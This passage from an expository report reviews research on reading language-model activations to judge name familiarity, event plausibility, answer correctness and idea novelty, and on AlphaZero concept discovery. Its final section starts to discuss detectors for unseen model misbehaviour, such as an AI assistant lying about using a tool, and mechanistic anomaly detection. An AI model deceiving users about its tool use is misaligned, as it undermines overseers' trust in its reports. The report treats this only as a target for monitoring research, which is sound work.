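Brzezinka separated two of these causes by comparing obscure real names with invented ones in four Polish models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test set had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names for each of four fields (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Each name appeared in a short question, such as "Who is Adam Małysz? Answer in one sentence." The invented names are in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles the name of the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

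The table gives the results for athletes. The AUROCs come from the label-free measures of how widely activity spreads across a layer's units, using the best layer for each comparison. The last column counts the famous athletes for whom all five of the model's answers were fully correct.

| Model size (parameters) | Famous vs. invented | Famous vs. obscure | Obscure vs. invented | Famous athletes always answered correctly |
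|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 of 42 |

The comparison of famous with obscure names is the best evidence that the score measures familiarity. All of those names are real, so the score can't be detecting artificial spellings. Name length explains little of the result. Token count separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.694 in the two smaller models and 0.518 in the two larger ones, which tokenize text differently.

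A test on another model family also supports this reading. Brzezinka tested the same Polish names on two versions of Google's Gemma 4. The score separated famous from invented cities and writers with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00, but reached only 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians, whose fame is more local to Poland. Gemma also answered few questions about the famous athletes correctly. The score seems to depend on what a particular model knows rather than on how famous a name is in general.

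The signal mostly carried over between fields. Brzezinka trained a probe to separate famous from invented names in one field and tested it in another, and the average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. The large drops all involved cities, where the question began "What is" instead of "Who is". A probe trained on cities fell as low as 0.637 on athletes. When cities and writers shared the neutral question "What do you know about...?", a probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly, though probes trained on cities still did somewhat worse on writers. So a small change in a question's wording can weaken a probe that otherwise works well, even when the names stay the same.

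### The comparison closest to "new or noise"

Obscure athletes are the best stand-in here for a new argument, and invented athletes are the best stand-in for noise. The model knows almost nothing about either group, but only the obscure names belong to real people. If the score measured only familiarity, its AUROC for separating the two groups would be about 0.5. The actual AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 for athletes, and from 0.65 to 0.82 across all four fields. A probe trained with labels reached 0.82 to 0.91 on athletes.

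When Brzezinka shuffled the labels, the threshold for beating chance at the best layer was roughly 0.70. That threshold came from famous and invented names, but the groups were the same size. Against it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 0.699 is not evidence of a difference, and the 4.5-billion-parameter model's 0.741 is weak evidence. The two larger models and the probes score high enough to be evidence of a difference.

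Even there, the activations may be responding to spelling. Invented names can contain unusual combinations of word pieces or seem slightly less plausible as Polish names. In the two larger models, the number of tokens alone separates obscure from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.515 in the smaller ones. So name length helps to distinguish the two groups mainly in the models with the higher scores. The models may also have seen some of the obscure athletes a few times in training. Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much the form of the invented names contributes, because this partial familiarity may account for some of the separation.

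Brzezinka counts a separation in either direction, so these figures also don't show whether a real but unfamiliar name scores higher or lower than an invented one.

However, this test is in one respect harder than the newspaper's task. A reader can't tell from the name "Roman Lewandowicz" alone that no such athlete exists, and some real person may well have that name. The text of a letter, though, often shows whether its argument makes sense. Random strings would probably also be easier to separate from real names than these carefully constructed ones. Poor results on invented names therefore don't prove that a detector will confuse new arguments with gibberish.

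### Familiar names and wrong answers

A model can distinguish real names from invented ones without being able to answer questions about the people accurately. The smallest Bielik model separated famous athletes from invented ones very well, but it didn't give five fully correct answers about any famous athlete. A common mistake was to identify the athlete correctly and then add an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The count was low partly because the strict grading also failed some answers that had been cut short. A more lenient standard raised the counts for the four models to 6, 16, 24 and 33 out of 42. Under either standard, accuracy rose steeply with model size, while the familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model.

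Brzezinka then tried to predict which famous athletes each model would get wrong. The results varied with the model and the grading standard. In the largest model, the spread of activations had an AUROC of 0.681, slightly below the 0.701 for the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. A probe reached 0.929, but that figure is very uncertain because the group with errors had only nine athletes.

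Comparing several answers to the same question did better. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. With five answers per question, it separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But that test included the obscure and invented athletes, so some of the method's success may come from detecting unfamiliar names.

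The Bielik models rarely acted on the familiarity signal. They refused twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented. The larger Gemma model, by contrast, refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. It refused more often for unfamiliar athletes, but at similar rates for obscure and invented ones.

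A similar problem would arise in a search for new arguments. The argument "Charge each car for its empty seats, and neighbors will share rides" mentions only familiar things. A detector that measured the familiarity of names would probably rate it as less novel than a letter that repeated the case for higher parking fees and quoted an obscure local consultant.

### From impossible to inconceivable

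Sentences about events test meaning more directly, because they can combine familiar words in ways that do or don't make sense. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 beginnings, such as "chilling a drink using", and gave each four endings. They asked 149 people to sort the completed sentences into categories and 50 others to rate how likely each event was.

| Category | Example ending | People who chose the intended category | Mean likelihood (0–100) |
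|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People could usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, a category the researchers labeled "nonsense" for them. But they rated the two as almost equally likely, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Their sense of what is meaningful therefore does not come from a simple threshold on likelihood.

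Hu and colleagues then measured the surprise of five language models, from a small GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, at each ending. In every model, average surprise rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Word frequency cannot explain this, because the inconceivable endings were more common in a large collection of text than the others. A program that predicted words only from counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens could not separate the four categories, so the language models had learned something about which events make sense.

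The order is a problem for a detector that flags whatever is most surprising. For the drink, it would tend to rank "yesterday" first, then "fire", then "snow". A workable new idea is possible but uncommon, so it is most like the improbable category, which falls between the ordinary and the absurd. An editor would have trouble finding such ideas by reading only letters with moderate average surprise, because an average hides a lot of variation and a long argument contains many sentences that are surprising for different reasons.

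### Plausibility in the activations

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested whether activations separate the categories better than surprise does. They used the sentences from *Shades of Zero* in matched pairs. For "Someone baked a cake inside an oven" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh", they recorded the activations at the final period and subtracted one set from the other. Most of what the two sentences share cancels out. Averaging the difference over many pairs gives a direction $v$ that runs from one category toward the other:

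$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^{+}-x_i^{-}\right).$$

The researchers classified each new pair by checking which sentence's activations lay further along $v$. The test sentences came from other collections and broke different rules. For instance, the impossible events in the training examples violated physics, while some test sentences, such as "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings," violated biology.

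In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. They also worked on sentences designed to mislead. "The laptop bought the teacher" reorders the words of an ordinary sentence. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense made of related words, whereas funding by "the traveler" is odd but possible. The directions reliably identified the nonsense in this last type of pair, while sentence probability systematically got it wrong, presumably because "microscope" fits the topic.

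The researchers also checked the directions against human judgement. They trained a simple model on people's answers about other events to predict the share of people who would call a given event possible, using either activations from Gemma 2 9B or sentence probability as input. They selected these examples to illustrate the difference.

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from probability |
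|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Cleaning a road and cleaning a cloud are both unusual, but the predictions based on activations differ widely between them. This is the clearest evidence so far that activations can distinguish unfamiliar content that makes sense from nonsense. Some evidence suggests that the directions also affect behavior. Unmodified, Gemma 2 2B completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with phrases such as "new engine". Adding the direction for improbable events produced "rubber band" among other endings, and adding the direction for inconceivable events produced "smile". The effect was uneven, and some endings were ordinary even with a direction added.

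These directions are much closer to probes than to novelty scores, because finding them required labeled sentences. Lepori and colleagues compared them with the main directions of variation in ordinary text, which can be computed without plausibility labels. The best of these, chosen using labels, still did worse overall. The activations contain information about plausibility, but a detector built without plausibility labels may miss it.

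As models grew larger or trained for longer, they first learned to separate inconceivable events from the rest, and learned to separate improbable events from impossible ones last. That last distinction matters most for finding workable ideas. A small model might help an editor throw out gibberish but be unable to tell a bold proposal from an impossible one. Below 2 billion parameters, the results were mixed even for the easier distinctions.

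A filter built on the direction that separates impossible from inconceivable events might also reject some new arguments in economics or law as nonsense, because many of them are abstract and hard to picture. Most of the inconceivable sentences in *Shades of Zero* put an abstract noun where a physical object should go, and Lepori and colleagues found that the direction was correlated with how easy people found a sentence to picture. However, the direction's success on sentences about laptops and teachers suggests that it measures more than abstractness.

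### Metaphors and other sentences that need a second reading

A new metaphor can break the same rules as an inconceivable sentence and still make sense. "The city charges rent on impatience" treats a feeling as property, but someone reading letters about parking fees can work out what it means. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their own examples. Levitating a feather "using the number five" is nonsense unless "the number five" refers to a particular hair dryer. They call this kind of reinterpretation coercion. They also added a period to each ending when testing the language models, because further words could make a meaningless sentence meaningful. For example, washing your hair with applause makes sense if the sentence goes on to say that the applause is playing on a speaker.

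Neither event study was designed to test metaphors, so the directions might place a good metaphor among the inconceivable sentences. For a fair test, researchers could pair new metaphors with meaningless sentences made from the same kinds of words, ask people to explain each one, and keep only the metaphors they understood. The learning test from the section on theory could also help. A model should predict "Drivers pay more because they won't wait for a cheaper space" more easily after reading the metaphor about rent, and should gain much less from reading a meaningless sentence about rent.

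Even a detector that passed all these tests would not yet detect new ideas, because unknown names and odd events are not ideas. Cleaning a road with a toothbrush, for example, is possible and highly unusual, but it offers no new argument. A detector of unfamiliar names or implausible events might also have flagged nothing in the OpenAI model's refutation of Erdős's 1946 conjecture, where only the combination of tools and problem was new. The experiments on names and events do not vary combinations of that kind.

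### What activations add to outputs

Reading activations requires access to a model's internals, so it is worthwhile only if the activations contain information that the outputs don't. Activations were a better guide to plausibility than sentence probability was. On famous and invented athletes, Brzezinka's label-free score reached 0.95 to 0.98, compared with 0.68 to 0.83 for uncertainty about the first token of the answer. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found a similar advantage in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on activations and a few dozen labeled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The written answers did not have the benefit of those labeled examples, but the linear model kept its advantage when it learned from other statistics and had no labels for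 the one it was estimating.

Results are more mixed when activations are used to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for right ones, using 50 labeled questions. On a science test, the resulting direction identified correct answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer's wording. But wording probability is a weak output measure, because a correct answer can have unlikely wording. The direction did not help with freely written answers to trivia questions. Using it to choose among five answers gave 35.3% correct, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five.

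Armstrong and colleagues also found that a direction works best on questions like those it was learned from. The direction learned from the science test also worked on most other tests of factual knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw confident but wrong answers, it beat the probability of the wording by 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction learned from TruthfulQA. On HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose the most natural ending for a passage, it did 11 to 27 points worse than probability in all three models tested.

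Activation probes showed only small gains over stronger alternatives. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe on activations with predictions from the question's features, including its broad category of difficulty. The probe was 2.4 percentage points better at predicting correct answers overall and 2.5 points worse for obscure subjects, but both differences were within the range of noise.

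In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to the output measures raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.002 to 0.004 when the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. In the database task, knowing which identifier was involved already gave an AUROC of 0.98, so there was little room for improvement.

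Useful activations can come from a model other than the one answering. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On standard tests, probes that read the model's own activations did no better than probes that read another model's. Much of the signal may therefore come from the question itself, such as its difficulty, and any capable model can pick it up. A newspaper could then run letters through an open model without access to the one that wrote them. But the result weakens the case that activations reveal something private about the model that wrote the letters.

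### Detectors that learned the wrong thing

Some apparent successes come from how researchers built the test. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors that read a model's internal states to find hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. A standard benchmark combined three tasks: answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into prose. For one Llama 2 model, annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of the responses on structured data, but in only 52% and 46% of the responses on the other two tasks.

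The researchers therefore tried a rule that ignored the response and labeled it a hallucination if and only if the task used structured data. This rule had an AUROC of 0.712, while the two versions of the leading detector had 0.733 and 0.746. A simple probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from activations, so a detector could easily learn to recognize the task instead of the hallucinations. Within that task, the leading detector had an AUROC of 0.395, worse than chance.

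The detectors also failed on new data. A probe that reached 0.795 on the original benchmark fell to 0.514 on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. All the methods tested this way scored between 0.48 and 0.55. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that earlier studies of truthfulness often relied on artificial statements unlike the text models produce.

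Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower targets, such as whether a model knows a particular name. Brzezinka's results support this, because the familiarity probes carried over well from athletes to writers and musicians, while the hallucination detectors did not carry over between benchmarks. "A new idea" is at least as broad a target as "a hallucination". A detector trained on new and familiar letters could likewise learn that new ideas tend to come from academics, or that familiar ones tend to be short.

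*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests why some properties are easier to detect from activations than others. A model decides whether to refuse, so its activations must encode that decision. An answer's correctness depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. The familiarity of a name and the plausibility of an event are probably closer to refusal, because both help a model predict text. Novelty has something in common with both refusal and correctness. A model may well represent how common an argument is, because that affects which words are likely to come next. But its activations need not encode whether anyone has ever made the argument before, since that is a fact about the world.

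## Measures of idea novelty checked against experts

A model's activations may not show whether anyone has made an argument before, but researchers can put the earlier work in the prompt and ask the model to compare the argument with it. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) did this with research ideas, then tried to predict experts' novelty grades from the models' activations.

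### Reading a novelty grade from activations

The ideas and grades come from RINoBench, a collection introduced in *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) and built from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers, about three per paper, had scored 6,410 papers for technical and empirical novelty. The researchers dropped every paper whose scores differed by more than one point, which left 3,535, and converted the average scores to a five-point scale. A grade of 1 means every aspect of the idea exists in earlier work, and a 5 means the idea is highly innovative. A language model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. After further quality checks, 1,381 ideas remained, each with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

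Schopf and colleagues first have a model reason about how an idea differs from the related papers. The model's instructions describe the five grades in words, without numbers. A probe then predicts a grade from the final layer's activations at the last reasoning token. The researchers insert that grade's description into the text, and the model continues with a written justification. The probe is a logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the activations into a probability for each grade. The researchers trained it on 1,104 graded ideas and tested it on the other 277.

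The probe differs from the novelty scores described so far because it is trained on labels and reads the activations of a model that is already assessing whether the idea is new, with the earlier work in its prompt. A Mahalanobis distance has none of these advantages.

Schopf and colleagues report that their method beat the best alternative by 22.30% on average, which is a relative gain. Their method's average macro-F1 over nine open models was 22.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the best alternatives scored about 18.

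### What guessing would score

F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of ideas given a certain grade that actually have it:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five grades, so the 15 test ideas with a grade of 1 count as much as the 87 with a grade of 3. A program that picks one of the five grades at random has a recall of 20% for every grade and a precision equal to that grade's share of the test set. Grade 1 has a share of 5.4%, which gives an F1 of 8.5. The average over all five grades is 18.5. If the program instead guesses each grade as often as it occurs, precision and recall both equal the grade's share, and the average is exactly 20.

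| Grade | Test ideas | Guessing in proportion | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | Probe, average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not novel) | 15 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 21.7 | 12.1 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 87 | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.9 |
| 4 | 81 | 29.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| 5 (highly novel) | 34 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Macro-F1 | 277 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 22.3 |

The probes' scores ranged from 20.0 to 25.2 across the nine models and averaged 22.3, only 2.3 points above proportional guessing. With 277 ideas, a guesser's score would vary by about 2.4 points (one standard deviation). Nine independent guessers would rarely average 22.3, so the probes probably detect some signal. But they all read responses to the same ideas, so chance may have raised their scores together. For highly novel ideas, which an editor would most want to find, the probes did no better than guessing.

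The result may also be inflated because Schopf and colleagues compared ten token positions on the same 277 test ideas. The other nine positions, from the first reasoning token to the end of the justification, averaged between 18.2 and 20.0. The higher average at the end of the reasoning could mean that the probe picks up a conclusion the model has just written. They compared the probe with prompting methods and fine-tuning, but not with a classifier trained on the written reasoning, so we don't know whether the activations contain any useful information beyond the text.

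Macro-F1 is a harsh measure because it penalizes giving a 4 to an idea graded 5 as much as giving it a 1. Claude Opus 4.5 scores below a random guesser on macro-F1 mainly because it never correctly identified a 1 or a 5. But Opus has the lowest average error, at about 0.8 grades, compared with 0.86 for answering 3 every time, 1.0 to 1.1 for the probes, and 1.20 for a proportional guesser. Schopf and colleagues prefer macro-F1 because average error favors cautious answers in the middle of the scale. That's a fair objection, but a probe with a strong signal would beat the constant answer on both measures.

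A model could also score well while giving poor explanations. Gemma 3 4B had the second-highest macro-F1, but about 40% of the known and new aspects it listed in its justifications had no support in the idea or the related papers.

### Famous papers that models recognize

Another problem is that models may have been trained on the papers behind the ideas. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), a check for whether the model recognized an idea flagged 72% of the ideas graded 5 and 33% of those graded 1, probably because the papers that reviewers found most novel became better known. A detector that labeled an idea novel whenever the model failed to recognize it would therefore rank these two groups backward, with an AUROC of about 0.31.

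A trained probe could use the same pattern in reverse by learning that familiar ideas tend to have high grades. For four of the models Schopf and colleagues used, the check flagged only 3% to 29% of the ideas, which limits the effect. However, the signal that the effect would have to explain is also limited.

Newer models do better when researchers ask them how novel an idea is. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* reports that grades from six systems separated ideas that reviewers had rated 4 or 5 from those rated 1 or 2 with an AUROC of 0.68. The test left out ideas rated 3, and recognizing the ideas could have helped the models here too.

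### Scores without labels

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested measures that need no examples of novelty. They had language models propose hypotheses for puzzles from recent preprints and asked the preprints' authors to rate them, which produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings. For 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, each pair rated by one scientist, they checked whether each measure picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated more novel. Measures based on perplexity, unusual word sequences and semantic distance all performed near chance. Semantic distance is the closest of these to an activation-based score because it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to summarize a text.

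The comparison is demanding because both hypotheses in a pair came from a model and addressed the same author's work, so they differed little in topic or polish. The choice of reference may also explain part of the failure. Hypotheses that resembled the author's own got lower novelty ratings, and an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with a drop of about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale. Distance was therefore somewhat informative when Bao and colleagues measured it from what a particular expert already had in mind. A newspaper could apply this by comparing letters with an editor's own list of known arguments instead of the whole archive.

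Training on the scientists' preferences helped a 14-billion-parameter model outperform the AI judges tested and match the scientists' choices more often than reviewers matched each other's.

### How far experts agree

*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) analyzed 98 research ideas that several experts had rated for novelty from 1 to 10. Pairs of experts gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was about 0.25.

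The paper concludes that its own method is close to the best possible, because its scores correlate at 0.37 with the experts' average, which is about as well as experts agree with each other. That underestimates the ceiling. Suppose each rating is the idea's true novelty plus an independent error, and two experts' ratings correlate at $r$. A perfect detector would then correlate with the average of $k$ experts at

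$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}.$$

When experts' ratings correlate with each other at $r=0.25$, the highest correlation a detector can be expected to reach is 0.5 with one expert and 0.71 with the average of three. Averaging cancels some of the experts' errors, so a detector can agree with a panel much better than its members agree with each other. A correlation of 0.37 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

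Experts agree more about novelty when they judge ideas against the same set of earlier papers. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), agreement between people was 0.42 when they judged ideas against a given set of retrieved papers and only 0.14 when they judged novelty in general. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two authors sorted 51 ideas into three categories after looking at the most relevant papers. Their kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.64. Of the eight disagreements they examined, four arose because one expert had overlooked details in a paper.

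Raw agreement can overstate how well experts agree, because some agreement happens by chance. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts agreed on 60% of 50 comparisons about which research question was less obvious. But one expert gave a particular verdict in 78% of cases and the other gave that verdict in 56%, so they would have agreed about 49% of the time by chance.

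The novelty of simple facts is much easier to judge. In *Semantic Novelty Detection and Characterization in Factual Text Involving Named Entities*, Ma, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) had people label statements such as one about Elon Musk acting in a sitcom, and the raters agreed with a kappa of 0.91. But annotators had written those statements to be surprising, and surprising facts about celebrities aren't new ideas.

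RINoBench removes disagreement with a one-point rule, which discarded 45% of the papers. The remaining grades are more reliable, but the rule leaves out ideas whose novelty experts dispute, and those could easily include an argument that nobody anticipated.

### Old ideas in new words

The method in *Navigating Ideation Space* scores an idea's novelty by searching for earlier papers with a similar problem, approach or finding. It scored a proposal for answering questions by "probabilistic opinion pooling" at 9.79, or almost entirely new. Experts gave the proposal an average of 5.67 because they recognized a known technique applied to a new field. The search had missed the older literature because papers there call the technique "linear opinion pooling".

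Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, give an example in which a paraphrase is less similar to the original idea, by a standard text-matching program, than several different ideas are. They had a language model write rephrased, shortened and slightly extended versions of published ideas, then trained the program to place each version $g_i$ close to its source $s_i$ and far from other ideas $s_j$. The training minimizes

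$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_j,g_i)/\tau}},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity of two embeddings and $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest competitors count. This improved the search for matching ideas. It is a promising way to make a distance ignore wording, at least for the kinds of rewording that appear in training.

Their novelty test is less convincing, because it counts every published idea as novel and every rewritten version as not novel. Journals publish minor variations, and reviewers gave 27% of RINoBench's ideas a grade of 1 or 2 (although some of those papers were rejected). The extended versions could also be mislabeled, since some combine two published ideas in a way that may be new. A program can do well on this test by recognizing rewrites of texts in its collection, without telling original papers from derivative ones.

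### AI judges in place of experts

Expert ratings are expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to grade novelty. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how stable such grades are. They collected 154 accepted papers that reviewers had praised for originality and 145 rejected papers whose originality had been disputed by reviewers. For a second comparison, they paired the praised papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from only the name of a research area. They assumed the generated ideas were less novel. A computer science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing the sources and agreed every time.

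One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea in the pair novel and the other not. Another prompt didn't mention reviewers and only asked which idea was novel. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and generated ideas in the pairs, leaving out the reviewers lowered accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. The two prompts led to different verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one verdict on each of those pairs must be wrong, even if some of the labels are wrong too.

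Giving judges access to earlier papers didn't reliably help. In one case, a judge, like the reviewers, first called a combination of two concepts novel. After reading separate papers about each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients. A judge that reasoned this way would also have dismissed the refutation of Erdős's 1946 conjecture.

The six judges scored between 61 and 81 on macro-F1 when classifying single human-written ideas as novel or not, compared with about 50 for guessing. But the novel and non-novel ideas came from the top and bottom tenths of the conference's ratings, so a judge could have succeeded partly by recognizing good papers.

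More recent models still disagree. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol searched for earlier work on 415 proposed experiments. Opus labeled 387 distinct from existing work and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled 298, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.27. AI judges may also favor AI writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9 and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in their expert ratings. A newspaper that used such a judge to check its novelty detector might end up with one that detects AI-written letters instead of new ideas.

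### Finding new concepts in a chess program

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people don't have, and did not need anyone to grade novelty. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations.

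The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations. They took the continuation it chose and others that it rated clearly lower, and looked for a vector $v$ such that

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every move } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after move $t$ in the better and worse lines. If $v$ put all its weight on one activation, that activation would have to be at least as high throughout the better line as in the worse one. The method favors vectors with mostly zero entries, to keep each concept simple. It reverses the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

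Most such vectors are useless because they describe ordinary chess ideas or fit a single position by accident. To filter the vectors, the researchers found other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and split these positions into a training set and a test set. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it to copy the final version's moves on the training set, then measured how much its agreement improved on the test set.

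The filter removes noise because accidental groupings don't generalize. If a vector picks out positions that have nothing in common, the student can memorize the answers to the training positions, but those answers won't help it with the test positions. What the student learns from some positions carries over to the rest only when they share something, such as a plan. The filter applies the idea of learning progress, from the section on theory, to held-out examples. A second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much improvement came from seeing good chess of any kind. The student trained on concept positions learned more, but it also played better in random positions, so some of the gain was general.

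This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the requirement that the student start with little agreement. Many of the rejected vectors may therefore have been concepts the student already knew rather than noise.

The next filter measures novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from grandmasters' games and from its own games, and found the main directions of variation in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from $k$ directions of each kind:

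$$\text{novelty}(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2.$$

If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty score is 0.2. Like relative Mahalanobis distance, the score subtracts one fit from another. A meaningless vector that neither set of games explains has a large error in both terms, so it doesn't automatically score high. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ tested. This removed another 27.1%, leaving under 2% of the original candidates.

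### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tested the remaining concepts. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
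| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall performance rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but the error is at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is probably still real, but less certain than the paper suggests.

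It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The study had no comparison in which they studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so they may only have become more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level look for such moves anyway. The puzzles in the two rounds may also have differed in difficulty, although the researchers assigned them at random.

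The grandmasters described some of the ideas as "something new" and "not natural", which supports the claim of novelty. In one position, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it from the start. The moved pawn weakens the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. The combination surprised the grandmasters, although chess players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen.

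### What chess makes possible

Each of these steps depends on a clear measure of success. AlphaZero's search can label one continuation as better than another because games end in a win, a loss or a draw. The student has a correct answer to copy, and can be tested on thousands of further positions to check whether it applies what it learned to them. It is reasonable to grade grandmasters against AlphaZero's moves because the program plays better than they do. Centuries of recorded games also give a good approximation of what people know.

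A newspaper looking for new arguments about traffic has no such answer key. In chess, a student that learned a bad plan would lose games, whereas the newspaper can't replay the town's traffic policy thousands of times to find out which argument leads to a better result. The learning test from the section on theory should remove random strings, but a fallacy, a slogan or a writer's style can be as easy to learn as a sound argument.

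Programming and formal mathematics are closer to chess, since tests and proof checkers can reject many wrong answers. People would have to make the final check on arguments about policy or ethics, and the studies of novelty ratings found low agreement among human judges.

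## Tests on model behaviour the detector had not seen

It is easier to decide whether an AI assistant lied about using a tool than whether an argument is new. Researchers can therefore keep one kind of misbehavior out of a detector's reference set, run the detector on examples of it, and count how many it flags. These experiments show whether the detector's score rises for meaningful content missing from the reference set, and how often it rises for harmless content.

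### An ordinary answer for an unusual reason

Most detectors look for unusual text. In 2022, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for ordinary outputs that a model produces in an unusual way.

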